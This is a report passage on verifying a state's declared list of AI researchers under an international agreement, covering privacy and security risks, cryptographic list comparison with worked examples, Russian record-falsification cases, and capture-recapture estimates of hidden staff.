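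European courts might not accept an agreement to share these records. In 2006 the EU's highest court annulled an earlier passenger-data agreement with the United States because the EU had used the wrong legal basis. In 2017 it ruled that the EU could not conclude a similar agreement with Canada as drafted, partly because Canada would have kept data on passengers after they left the country without any evidence that they posed a risk. The 2012 agreement with the United States lets officials keep bookings for up to 15 years. A verifier would also want long histories, including those of researchers who seem to have left the field, as the hidden sixty do. Negotiators would have to explain to the court why verification requires the records of several thousand innocent people.

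### Rosters and the people on them

The case for strict limits rests on security as well as privacy. A complete roster of a country's AI researchers would help anyone who wanted to recruit, threaten or kill them.

In 2015 the US government's Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of 21.5 million people. The files listed family members, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, which a foreign intelligence service could use to put pressure on someone. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

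According to the *Washington Post*, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The stolen files covered State Department staff but not CIA officers, so an embassy employee missing from the files might be a spy. A verifier would use the same comparison to find a hidden AI team. States with no illegal project may therefore still resist the check, because it could also expose people with a legitimate reason to work undercover.

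Attackers killed four scientists with links to Iran's nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and a fifth, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020. In June 2025 Israeli strikes killed more than a dozen others, including Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy agency. The UN Security Council had named both Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi in a 2007 sanctions resolution. Iran complained that Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan had met international inspectors shortly before he was killed in 2012.

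No public evidence shows that the killers used the UN's list or the inspectors' notes, and Israel had extensive intelligence of its own. Still, a government that had watched this happen would have good reason to withhold from its rivals the names of the few hundred people critical to its AI programme. The threat to those people may be greatest during a crisis, when a rival believes they are about to give their country a decisive advantage.

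### How far narrow, logged access answers the worry

Supporters of verification can reply that the verifier does not need unrestricted access to the records. In the invented state, an inspector could check 150 random entries and ask about the 300 people who left the declared AI companies, which would mean opening 450 files. The inspector could read them in a secure room without taking copies, and the state could keep the other supporting records at home. A log of every search would show if an analyst had looked up 400 people in one evening without a reason.

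The agreement could also leave out information that the verifier rarely needs to confirm someone's employer and role, such as a home address, a photograph or the names of relatives. An employer's name would help a recruiter, but someone planning an attack would also want to know where the person sleeps and when they travel. This is a strong argument against the version of MIRI's Article IX that adds researchers' whereabouts.

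For many researchers, the list would reveal little new. Anyone can collect the names of 356 DeepSeek authors from the company's papers. The added danger is mainly to people who have never been publicly named, such as the engineers who keep large training runs going. Combining facts that are now in separate places also adds to the danger.

These measures address much of the concern about careless or corrupt staff, but they are less effective against hackers. The intruders at the personnel agency used a contractor's stolen login, so a log would have recorded them as an authorised user. A verification body would be an obvious target. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. A log can show afterwards which files somebody opened, but it cannot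 undo the exposure of people's career histories and relatives.

Narrow access protects staff least when the recipient itself intends to misuse the names. A rival government could obey every rule for five years, memorise the names of the 200 most important people and act on that knowledge in a crisis. The agreement's penalties would hardly deter a government that had already decided to kill scientists. An international body should therefore hold the list and give rivals only the cases it cannot resolve. That body would still employ citizens of the rival states, so the safest design would hide most of the names from everyone outside the declaring state, which encrypted comparison might allow.

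## Can lists be compared without either side handing over its data?

A cryptographic technique called *private set intersection* lets two parties find out which entries their lists share while each keeps its other entries secret. A neighbouring government could use it to learn which people on its own roster of AI researchers also appear on the invented state's list, without seeing anyone else on that list. The invented state would not learn who was on the roster. This would reduce the danger to listed staff, but the state could still submit a dishonest list.

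### Why hashing the names fails

More simply, both sides could *hash* the names on their lists and compare the results. A hash function turns any text into a long number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody can run the function backwards. If two governments hashed names and birth dates in the same way, equal numbers would mean the same person.

*Information Sharing Across Private Databases* (Agrawal, Evfimievski and Srikant, 2003) explains the flaw in comparing hashed lists. Anyone who receives the hashes can hash a guess and look for a match. A million names combined with 30 years of birth dates make about 11 billion guesses, which a modern graphics processor can work through in seconds. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that a computer can recover Social Security numbers from their hashes just as fast.

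### Two lists of five names

Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by adding encryption with *commutative* keys, which give the same result in either order. Raising numbers to a power has this property, since (x³)⁵ equals (x⁵)³. The protocol keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes the power very hard to work out from the result.

Suppose the neighbour's roster contains Amari, Brandt, Costa, Duval and Eriksen, and the state's list contains Amari, Costa, Duval, Farah and Greco. The prime is 23, the neighbour's secret key is 3 and the state's is 5.

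1. Both sides hash their names, raise each hash to the power of their own key and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. Amari's hash is 13, and 13³ is 2,197, so the neighbour's number for Amari is 12.
2. The neighbour sorts its five numbers, so that their order gives nothing away, and sends them to the state.
3. The state applies its own key to each number and returns the result beside the number it received. The neighbour sees that 12 has become 18, so 18 is Amari's number under both keys.
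4. The state encrypts its own five names with its key, sorts the numbers and sends them: 3, 4, 9, 13 and 18.
5. The neighbour applies its key to these, which gives 4, 18, 16, 12 and 13, and looks for the numbers of the people on its roster.

| Name | Hash | Neighbour's number (key 3) | State's number (key 5) | Under both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amari | 13 | 12 | 4 | 18 |
| Brandt | 6 | 9 | Not on the list | 8 |
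| Costa | 3 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Duval | 18 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Eriksen | 8 | 6 | Not on the list | 2 |
| Farah | 2 | Not on the roster | 9 | 16 |
| Greco | 12 | Not on the roster | 18 | 13 |

The neighbour finds 18, 12 and 4, so Amari, Costa and Duval are on the list. It does not find 8 or 2, so it can ask where Brandt and Eriksen work. It sees the state's other two entries only as 16 and 13. It would need the state's key to test whether 16 is Farah. It could try all ten possible keys with a prime as small as 23, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. The state learns only that the roster has five names.

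The method takes little computation. The two sides together perform about twice as many encryptions as there are names on the two lists combined. A list of 3,000 and a roster of 70,000 would need 146,000 encryptions, which a desktop processor from 2001 could have finished in about 49 minutes. Newer protocols are much faster. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which software compared about a million records from each of three organisations in ten seconds.

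Two teams at LinkedIn already use commutative encryption to combine their data when they test the company's AI systems for racial bias (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). Both teams work for the same employer, so they have less reason to cheat than two rival governments.

The neighbour could abuse the method by putting far too many people on its roster. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a participant that enters every possible name can learn the other side's whole list. The state can see how long the roster is, so an agreement could set a maximum length.

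### Counts, employers and misspelt names

A small change makes the protocol return only a count. In step 3, the state sorts its results and leaves out the numbers it received. The neighbour would then find three matches without learning whose they were. The count would be enough to test a claim that nine in ten of the state's published AI authors are on its list.

Repeated counts can still expose individuals. If the neighbour submits 300 names, then resubmits 299 of them, and the count falls by one, the neighbour learns that the person left out is on the list. Agrawal and colleagues suggest limiting how much successive queries overlap and keeping a record of every answer.

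Verslype and colleagues developed their protocol with a government body that links citizens' data. The protocol sends the results to a third party, which could be an international verification body. The third party sees matching people under pseudonyms and can receive information attached to their records, such as their employer, but cannot read the records of anyone who does not match. The organisations that supply the data learn nothing new. These protections depend on the third party not colluding with any of the suppliers.

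To look for omissions, the verification body could use this protocol to compare the neighbour's roster of former AI staff with the wage records of everyone the state left off its list. Each match would identify a former AI researcher in an undeclared job and name the employer.

Misspelt names are a bigger problem. "Brandt" and "Brand" have unrelated hashes, so these protocols treat them as different people. One solution is to divide each name into pairs of neighbouring letters and count the pairs that two names share. "Muller" has five pairs and "Mueller" has six, and they share four. Agrawal and colleagues find similar documents in the same way, by counting shared words. But this method has to compare every name on one list separately with every name on the other. By their formula, comparing a list of 3,000 names with a roster of 70,000 would take about 4.6 billion encryptions, roughly 32,000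 times as many as exact matching.

Each side could instead add likely spellings before encrypting, which would take less computation. Ten spellings per person would need only ten times as many encryptions as exact matching, but would also produce more false matches. A matching rule can't be more accurate on encrypted records than on open ones. In practice the results may be worse, because nobody can read two records with a borderline linkage score and decide whether they belong to the same person. Where both sides have passport numbers, they should compare those first.

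### Estonian students and their taxes

Estonia has used a broader technique on its tax records, *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate with data that none of them can read. Of the students who enrolled in computing degrees there between 2006 and 2012, 43% had dropped out by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that employers were hiring students before they graduated. Researchers had to link education records with tax records to find out, but tax secrecy law made this very difficult.

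*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes the solution, in which software divided every value into three random-looking parts and sent one to each of three organisations: two government IT bodies and Cybernetica, the company that developed the system. A salary of €1,500 might become 812, 4,310 and −3,622. No organisation could work out a salary from its own part, but each could add up its parts of many salaries. Adding the three totals together then gave the sum of the salaries.

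The study used 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records. Preparing them for analysis took 384 hours and 35 minutes of computing, or about 16 days. The work lasted from March to the end of June 2015, partly because mistakes were hard to spot in data that nobody could see. The software treated most students as having no income because of the way it handled missing values. Correcting this took about six days, and then another eight because an analyst ran the old version again. Another mistake made some charts unusable, and the team found it too late to correct them all. In a check on AI staff, a similar mistake could lead to a false accusation.

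The researchers found that computing students on bachelor's courses did not work more than other students. They also ran the study on conventionally anonymised data. Anonymisation removed 10% to 30% of the sample because those people had unusual combinations of characteristics, and a verifier would often be most interested in them.

Estonia's data protection regulator decided that the encrypted study needed no permission because it did not process personal data. According to a UN handbook (2023), a later legal analysis found that this precedent could be upheld under the GDPR. However, lawyers at the University of Göttingen advised checking each new study to make sure it released only summary statistics. A verifier looking for omissions eventually needs names, so the Estonian decision would not let a German pension authority answer the question about the researcher in Munich.

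Two features of the Estonian system would also have to change. The education ministry sent the students' identity numbers directly to the tax authority, outside the encrypted system. If a verifier did the same, it would reveal whom it suspected. Any of the three organisations could also stop the calculation by switching off its server. This gave the finance ministry's IT centre control over the tax data, but a cheating state could use the same power to block a query it didn't want answered.

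### Fixing a list in advance

A state that keeps its list secret might change it after learning what the verifier wants to check. To prevent this, the state can first publish a *commitment*, a number that reveals nothing about the list but would no longer match it if the state altered an entry.

Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, apply this to missile silos. In their example, a state promises to keep 200 of its 300 silos empty. It hashes the name of each empty silo together with a long random number and publishes the 200 hashes. Because these numbers are secret, others can't identify the silos by hashing guesses. Later, random numbers from a public source determine which entries the state must reveal. Patton and Podvig suggest using a source at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake signals and public transport data. Anyone can then hash the revealed entries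 and compare them with the published hashes.

The invented state could commit to its 3,000 names, employers and roles in the same way. If the random source chose 150 entries, the state would reveal those and keep the other 2,850 secret. Checking those 150 thoroughly would be as likely to expose a false entry as checking 150 randomly chosen entries from an open list.

Random samples are much worse at finding duplicates. If the state had padded its list by entering 60 people twice, a sample of 150 would have only about a 14% chance of including both entries for at least one of them. Commutative encryption of passport numbers would expose these duplicates immediately, because the same passport number always gives the same result under one key.

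Commitments can also help with omissions. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a system for North Korea, which might fear that a full declaration of its nuclear sites would give the United States a list of targets. The system uses a *Merkle tree*, which hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole declaration. North Korea would publish only that hash. It could later prove that a site was in the declaration by revealing that entry and a few other hashes from the tree.

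Their tree has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map of North Korea, whether or not the point has a site. The United States could name a point, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there. A verifier could likewise name one of the 300 people who left the declared AI companies, and the state would have to show whether that person was already on its list. A tree with a place for every possible passport number might be too large to be practical, but Philippe and colleagues point to other structures for such cases.

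### What the encryption cannot check

These methods protect the data each side enters, but they do not show that the data are true or complete. Suppose Brandt is on the hidden team and the state expects the neighbour to look for Brandt. The state could secretly add Brandt to the names it encrypts. The neighbour would then find a match, even though Brandt was not on the official list.

Gong and colleagues would prevent this by using Merkle trees to check that participants have not changed their data. The state would then have to decide what to do about Brandt before the comparison. If it left Brandt off its list, the neighbour would have a reason to ask questions. If it gave Brandt a false job at a declared laboratory, a random sample might include that entry, and an inspector could visit the laboratory and ask to meet Brandt. But the state could still omit people who are on nobody's roster.

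### Records signed when they were created

A *digital signature* makes later changes to a record detectable. The issuer uses a secret key to calculate a number from the record's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number matches the record. If somebody changes one digit of a salary, the check fails. Gong and colleagues describe a form of private set intersection, called authorized PSI, in which an authority trusted by both sides must sign each of one party's entries.

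Biometric passports already work this way. The chip contains the holder's name, birth date and photograph, signed by the issuing country. A border officer can use the signature to detect a forged chip, but not false information that the country itself put in a genuine passport, such as a false name.

Payroll records would have the same weakness. If the employer signed each record on payday and the tax agency signed it again on receipt, it would be harder for the state to rewrite old records after a verifier asked about them, especially if the agency sent a commitment abroad every month to prevent backdating. But the institute could still sign sixty false job titles. Signatures from organisations outside the state's control, such as a foreign payroll contractor or the neighbour's visa office, would be stronger evidence.

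A signature also cannot reveal a record that the state withholds. The tax agency could give every worker a signed receipt to prove later that their wage record had existed. But that would expose the hidden team only if one of its sixty members was willing to show the receipt to the verifier.

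## How could a state falsify the records, and what would limit it?

The invented state's government writes the list of AI staff and can also edit the tax files a verifier checks it against. If the two agree, either both are accurate or officials have falsified both in the same way, and the verifier cannot tell which from the comparison alone.

The verifier should question even a perfect match between the list and the records. If ordinary causes such as secondments create discrepancies in 5% of honest entries, a true list of 3,000 names should show about 150. If the comparison finds none, somebody has probably reconciled the list with the records. An honest ministry might do that too, for example by compiling its list from the tax files, so the verifier should find out how the state made the list before suspecting falsification.

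The best-documented recent falsifications are Russian, partly because a black market in leaked Russian databases has let outsiders compare what the government recorded at different times. In these cases officials withheld files, invented people and listed employers for them.

### A first tax number at 48

In August 2019 a man shot dead Zelimkhan Khangoshvili in central Berlin. Khangoshvili was a Georgian asylum seeker who had fought against Russia in Chechnya. Police caught the gunman, whose Russian passport was genuine but named a man who did not exist, Vadim Sokolov, born in August 1970.

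Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public and leaked data, established this with several news organisations. According to its *Suspected Assassin In The Berlin Killing Used Fake Identity Documents* (2019), two sources with access to Russia's central passport database found nobody with Sokolov's name and birth date. Border officers check travellers against that database, so either someone had told them to let him through or officials had deleted his entry after the arrest. Bellingcat thought deletion was more consistent with earlier cases.

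The investigators guessed that whoever deleted Sokolov's entry in one state register might have forgotten his tax file, and they were right. According to Bellingcat's *New Evidence Links Russian State to Berlin Assassination* (2019), he had received his first tax number on 23 July 2019, at 48, six days before he applied for a French visa. A government website confirmed that the number was valid.

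The tax file also contained the number of an identity document supposedly issued in Moscow in 2015. Bellingcat held leaked copies of a database of Moscow residents from 2016 and 2018, found the number in neither, and concluded that officials had probably created the document in 2019 and backdated it. Bellingcat's *Identifying The Berlin Bicycle Assassin* (2019), published two months later, nevertheless dates the earliest reference to Sokolov in Russian registers to September 2015. That may be the date written on the record, and only a copy made at the time can show that the entry existed then.

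Even the false details helped the investigators, because each gave them a place to visit or a person to ask. At Sokolov's registered address in Bryansk, a reporter found a man in his eighties who had never heard of him. Sokolov's visa application listed his employer as a St Petersburg construction company, whose chief executive denied having employed him. The company shared a telephone number with a firm owned by the defence ministry.

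The gunman was really Vadim Krasikov. Officials had also removed most traces of him from state databases, and somebody had changed the times and locations in the call records of the phone he used as Sokolov. The investigators worked out how the changes had been made and reversed many of them, as Bellingcat's *"V" For "Vympel"* (2020) explains. They also found a contact number for his wife's car in a leaked 2018 car register, which nobody could now delete. A Berlin court convicted Krasikov of murder in 2021. Russia got him back in a prisoner exchange in 2024, and the Kremlin then acknowledged that he belonged to the FSB, the Russian security service.

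France had enough information to be suspicious before the murder. The St Petersburg address on the visa application did not exist, and European records showed no earlier visa or trip by Sokolov. The consulate still gave him a six-month, multiple-entry visa. Even when a state has no control over a foreign record, its deception can go unnoticed if no official reads the record carefully.

### 305 cars at one address

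Another case is more useful to a verifier looking for a hidden team, because investigators found a whole unit rather than one man. After the Netherlands named the four officers it had caught outside the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, Bellingcat looked them up in old Russian databases. One of them, Aleksei Morenets, had a Lada registered in 2011 to the address of Unit 26165, a hacking unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018) reports that a search for the same address returned the full names and passport numbers of 305 people and, in most cases, their mobile numbers.

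Bellingcat did not confirm that all 305 were intelligence officers, and some may have been support staff or people who had since left. But the search worked again in 2020, when *Russian Vehicle Registration Leak Reveals Additional GRU Hackers* used it to examine another unit. It also worked at an FSB special operations centre, where 191 people besides the officer under investigation had registered their cars.

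The state had been careful with these people's passports but apparently hadn't realized that the car register could be used to identify its staff. The sixty researchers at the invented state's institute might similarly overlook that a parking permit could identify them.

Passport files exposed two other GRU officers. They travelled to Salisbury, England, in March 2018 as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, and Britain accused them of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for the British. Bellingcat's *Skripal Poisoning Suspect's Passport Data Shows Link to Security Services* (2018) compares Petrov's file with those of three other men who had the same name and date of birth. The other three had earlier documents and addresses, but Petrov's history began in 2009. His file also bore a stamp forbidding staff to give out any information.

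The two men's passport numbers were only three apart. Bellingcat's *Skripal Suspects Confirmed as GRU Operatives* (2018) found that Petrov's was also 26 away from one that another GRU officer had used under a false name. Each passport might have passed inspection alone, but together they showed that one office had issued them as a batch.

Some of the FSB officers who followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning in 2020 had even weaker cover identities. Two of these identities had no tax number, car or registered home, although officers had flown around Russia under them for years. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) also found that an officer usually kept his first name and birthday, changed his birth year by one and took his wife's or girlfriend's maiden name. Software that accepts near matches on dates could help link such identities to the real ones.

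These cases are not evidence of how often falsification fails, because investigators exposed all of them. Petrov and Boshirov's identities lasted nine years and got them into several European countries. In every case, an attack or an arrest first gave investigators a name, a face or a flight to look for. A verifier checking sixty people who have done nothing conspicuous would start with much less information.

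### What Russia changed afterwards

Russia responded to the Skripal reports by locking sensitive passport files. When a source searched for the number in Sokolov's tax file, the system returned a notice that the person was protected by law. Officials also deleted the real and invented identities of the exposed GRU officers and records of their close relatives. Records now listed the Russian state as the owner of flats that Bellingcat had traced to two of the officers.

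A state can hide what a file contained by locking or deleting it, but someone with an older copy of the records may then be able to tell whose files the state wanted to hide. This is weaker evidence where the state also protects the files of judges and witnesses, as Russia does, because a hidden file could belong to one of them.

In December 2020, soon after the Navalny investigation, the lower house of Russia's parliament passed a bill against sharing data about security officers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Hide Security Officers' Data After Navalny Poisoning Revelations* (2020). A later bill would have let the authorities remotely edit and delete customer data held by banks, telephone companies and internet firms, according to Euromaidan Press' *FSB seeks to expand digital surveillance powers in Russia* (2023).

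A law passed in February 2025 is worded less directly. As prosecutors in Russia's Starokulatkinsky district explain it, security agencies may order a database's owner to give them access so that they can "process" data about their own staff and confidential helpers. Russian law counts alteration and deletion as processing, according to Gorodissky's *Data Protection in the Russian Federation*. The FSB therefore appears to have a legal way to change a private company's records about an FSB officer.

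Russia's FSB can probably obtain copies of any Russian organisation's databases. Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025) describes a bill that would let the service demand them when it needs them for its work. According to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *putin Has Turned the fsb into a State Within a State* (2026), which comes from a government at war with Russia, the power took effect on 1 April 2026. Officials could use a copy to make their own false records match the organisation's original, though the copy would not let them change the original.

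Russia has also made leaking more dangerous. Meduza's *Too much is slipping through* (2025), a translation of an investigation by the Russian outlet Verstka, describes a new offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. Between 2022 and 2025, the black-market price of a person's passport data rose from about 1,400 roubles to 9,500, and the price of border-crossing records rose from 2,500 to as much as 33,000. Fewer insiders were willing to sell, but some still did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that one firm counted 225 leaks from large companies in 2025.

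An international verifier could hardly buy stolen files, so it would need lawful ways to obtain the same kinds of evidence. It should also expect a state to close any gap that an accusation reveals.

### Invented staff on real payrolls

A state can falsify a private company's records without the company's help. For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs abroad under borrowed, stolen or invented identities and taken most of their pay. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described one scheme that had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies.

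A month later a court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers at 309 companies. She kept their work laptops at her home so that they seemed to be in the United States. The tax and social security authorities received false reports that much of the workers' income belonged to the Americans whose identities the workers had stolen. A payroll entry, a tax filing and a professional profile could therefore all show one person holding a job that a stranger in another country was doing, because all three contained the same claims that one applicant had made to one employer.

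Professional-network profiles are especially easy to falsify. Amazon's head of security, Stephen Schmidt, wrote in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Some had taken over the dormant LinkedIn accounts of real engineers, and the applicants increasingly sought AI jobs. An account opened in 2015 is therefore weak evidence that its current user has a ten-year career. A copy of the page saved before the takeover would be better evidence.

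AI has made the deception easier to maintain. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once they were hired. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) discusses the related problem of informants who make up intelligence to sell. It notes that convincing false photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's support, but now anyone can generate them. A government already has that support, so AI would mainly save it labour. For example, a language model can quickly write sixty detailed life stories that do not contradict one another, a tedious task for people.

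The North Korean workers' deception depended on employers never meeting them. It would be much harder to deceive an inspector who can choose a name from the list, visit the laboratory and ask that person to explain last month's work.

### Which records the state controls

A verifier can rank its sources by how much control the declaring state has over them. The ranking below starts with the records the state controls most.

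| Source | What the declaring state could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own registers | Add, change, lock or delete entries | Older copies, and the officials who make the changes |
| Records of domestic companies | Order the company to change them | More people know, and foreign auditors or parent companies may have copies |
| Profiles on foreign platforms | Tell people what to write or remove | The platform's own log of edits, and saved copies |
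| Other states' visa archives | Tell applicants to lie | It cannot correct the lie later |
| Foreign universities' records | Very little, short of hacking or bribery | They cover only people who studied abroad |
| Copies saved before the agreement | Dispute that they are genuine | They show nothing about later jobs |

Control over a record depends on who supplied the information as well as who stores it. Sokolov supplied the false address in his French visa file, but once France had stored it, Russia could not replace it with a better one. A false statement to a foreign consulate therefore limits what the state can plausibly claim later.

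The order depends on which country declares the list. LinkedIn is a foreign platform if China declares its staff, but if the United States does, LinkedIn is a domestic company and the large American visa archive is one of the declaring state's own registers. To check an American list, China would have to rely more on its own visa files, other countries' records and copies it had already made.

This ranking is a practical test of independence. The verifier should ask who could order a change to each record before counting how many agree. The invented state's tax and pension files may belong to different agencies with different software, but if one minister can order both to change an entry, they are close to a single source. A tax file and a Canadian work permit are much more independent of each other.

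Old copies are at the bottom of the table because a state cannot rewrite copies that others already hold. Bellingcat relied on this when it checked officers against databases leaked years before the officers became notorious. The verifier should therefore start saving papers, profiles and company registers well before a state has a reason to edit them, which probably means before negotiations begin. It should also publish a cryptographic commitment to each collection when it saves it. Otherwise the accused state could claim that the verifier had invented the evidence, and a neutral party would have no way to judge.

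An agreement could extend this protection to confidential records by having each state commit to its existing payroll and tax files on the day of signing, without revealing them. A state could still falsify the files before then, but it could not change them later to suit the verifier's questions.

### What a false career costs

Suppose the invented state falsely claims that one of the sixty has left AI research to teach mathematics at a provincial university. If the verifier checks only the university's payroll and the tax file, the state needs two false entries to support the claim.

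The more records a verifier checks, the more a state must falsify. Suppose the state hides an AI researcher by listing her as a university teacher. If a neighbouring country's visa records show that she named a declared AI company as her employer when she visited for a conference in 2025, the false teaching job must start after that visit, and her pension contributions must move to the university in the month it starts. The university needs a timetable with her name on it, colleagues who recognise her and students who remember her lectures. If her husband still works in the capital and their children still go to school there, the family needs an explanation for living 600 kilometres from her job. Her former co-authors abroad may also write to ask how she is.

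A few officials could change the computer files for sixty people in a few days. Finding people to support the false careers is harder. If each career needs three people outside the team, such as a dean, a payroll clerk and a supposed colleague, another 180 people must keep the secret. Suppose each has a 1% chance of revealing it to the verifier in a given year. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one does is about 84%. With a 0.1% chance each, it falls to about 16%. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic. They also may not decide separately, since a state that frightens one of these people will probably frighten them all.

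A sensible state would choose an easier lie and disguise the jobs of real staff. The inconspicuous institute can really employ the sixty, pay them, deduct their tax and register them at their real addresses, while falsely listing them as maintenance engineers. Almost every record will then agree with the others because almost every record is true. The need for consistency makes it hard to invent people and employers, but only slightly harder to give real staff misleading job titles. To detect those titles, the verifier has to use salaries, past careers and conversations with the staff.

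### Whether forgeable records are worth checking

Baker and colleagues would not base an agreement on such records. Their plan for overseeing large-scale computing has six main layers. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and three use people: whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. Financial audits, whose documents can be forged, only supplement these layers. Even whistleblowing and interviews may fail, depending on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they remain and how well they lie.

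One argument for checking more records is that audits complement whistleblowing by increasing the number of people who could report a deception. A secret team of sixty whose employment nobody checks has sixty people who might talk, plus their managers. If the verifier asks for payrolls, pension files and university timetables, the state must also involve the people who keep them. Even if the audit misses the forgery, a clerk who helped with it may later go to the verifier.

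That argument holds only if the forgery involves a clerk who can reach the verifier and expects to be safe afterwards. If a security agency can edit a company's database remotely, as the 2023 Russian bill proposed, the company's staff may never notice.

In the Berlin case, Russia gave a man who did not exist a valid passport, a tax number and proof of a job, which is the kind of forgery that worries Baker and colleagues. But it could not make those documents agree with databases that had already leaked, or with the people living at his address. The investigators, however, had old copies of the databases, a reporter who could go to Bryansk and the freedom to telephone Sokolov's supposed employer. A verifier without these would have entered Sokolov's details on the government's website, received a valid tax number and accepted the record.

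## How much would several records prove together?

Vadim Sokolov's false documents supported one another, and another from the same government would have added nothing. Records that agree are strong evidence only if they would probably disagree if the claim were false. Statisticians can estimate how strong the evidence is, but their estimates depend on assumptions that a cheating state would try to violate.

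### Estimating how many people are missing

A *capture-recapture estimate* uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to work out how many people are on neither. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Biologists later used it to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many fish in the next catch had marks.

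The estimated total number of covered persons is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of people on both. Suppose a state declares 3,000 people, and a verifier finds 800 covered persons in a second source, such as conference programmes. If 760 of them are on the state's list, N is 3,000 × 800 / 760, or about 3,158. The state's list contains 95% of the people in the second source, so it probably contains about 95% of all covered persons.

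That leaves 158 people missing from the list. The verifier can name 40 of them and infers that another 118 are in neither source. Chance alone could make the total wrong by about 43 in either direction. The 40 names prove that the list is incomplete, and the estimate indicates roughly how many people it omits.

In the invented state, the government has kept the hidden sixty away from conferences as well as off the list. The verifier again finds 800 covered persons in the second source, but this time all 800 are on the list. N is then 3,000 × 800 / 800, or 3,000. The result also looks precise, because if the 800 were a random sample of covered persons, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than about ten were missing.

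The estimate's error shrinks gradually as the state hides its team less thoroughly. In this table, the second source lists 750 of the declared staff, or one in four.

| Hidden researchers' chance of being in the second source | Number found there | Estimated number missing (true number: 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, the same as declared staff | 15 | 60 |
| 5% | 3 | 12 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

### What the formula assumes

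*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in Gaza, gives four conditions for a two-list estimate. Statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) give a fifth, that neither list includes anyone who does not belong on it (Hammond, Hassell and colleagues, 2025, *Coverage estimation for admin-based population size estimation*).

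| Condition | How it could fail for AI staff | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins or leaves between the two dates | The list dates from January and the second source from June | New recruits look like omissions |
| Everyone has the same chance of appearing, and it is above zero | Well-known researchers are likelier to be declared and to publish | Estimate too low |
| Being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other | The state keeps its team out of both | Estimate too low |
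| Nobody makes matching mistakes | Software fails to connect two spellings of a name | Estimate too high |
| Both lists contain only covered persons | The second source includes people who have left for a bank | Estimate too high |

These errors can make it look as if there is a hidden team, or conceal a real one. If matching software missed 2% of the 800 true matches, m would fall to 784 and N would rise to 3,061. An honest state with a complete list would then seem to be hiding 61 people. The invented state would get the same estimate, because its hidden sixty are in neither source, and the estimate would be almost exactly right by accident.

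Even when nobody is hiding, the estimate can be far too low if some people are much more likely than others to appear on any list. Binette and Steorts work through such a case, in which two lists together cover 20% of the population and the formula gives only five ninths of the true total.

### Censuses and trafficking victims

After each census, the US Census Bureau surveys a sample of areas and applies the same formula to the overlap. The survey team draws up its own list of addresses to keep the two counts independent, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains. The survey also has gaps, and the share of occupied homes where it got no interview rose from 3.6% in 2010 to 16.8% in 2020.

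People who are hard to count also tend to be hard to survey. Wachter (2008), in *The future of census coverage surveys*, estimates that the US census and its follow-up survey together missed about 3 million more people in 1990 than the formula allowed for, and about 2.5 million more in 2000. The additional people missed in 1990 included about 5.6% of African-American men. Statisticians detected the gap only by comparing the results with a separate estimate based on births, deaths, migration and health insurance for the elderly. The government was trying to count these people, whereas a state with a secret project would be trying to keep its team out of the records.

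Two lists alone cannot reveal this problem, because they don't show how many people both have missed. Račinskij (2022), in *Adjusting for the dependence bias in the coverage estimation*, reports that England and Wales therefore used a separate estimate of occupied households to correct their censuses. The correction added about 230,000 people in 2001 and 584,000 in 2011, when it was about 1% of the population. In the invented state, a 1% error would be 30 people, half the size of the hidden team.

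The method can work well when a government wants a full count and has an outside check. The ONS had to correct every local authority for this problem in 2011, but only five in 2021. The separate household estimate agreed closely with the main one, according to an abstract for the ISI World Statistics Congress. The nearest equivalent for AI staff would be a running account of everyone who has trained or worked in the field, minus those who the verifier has confirmed have died, emigrated or taken a new job.

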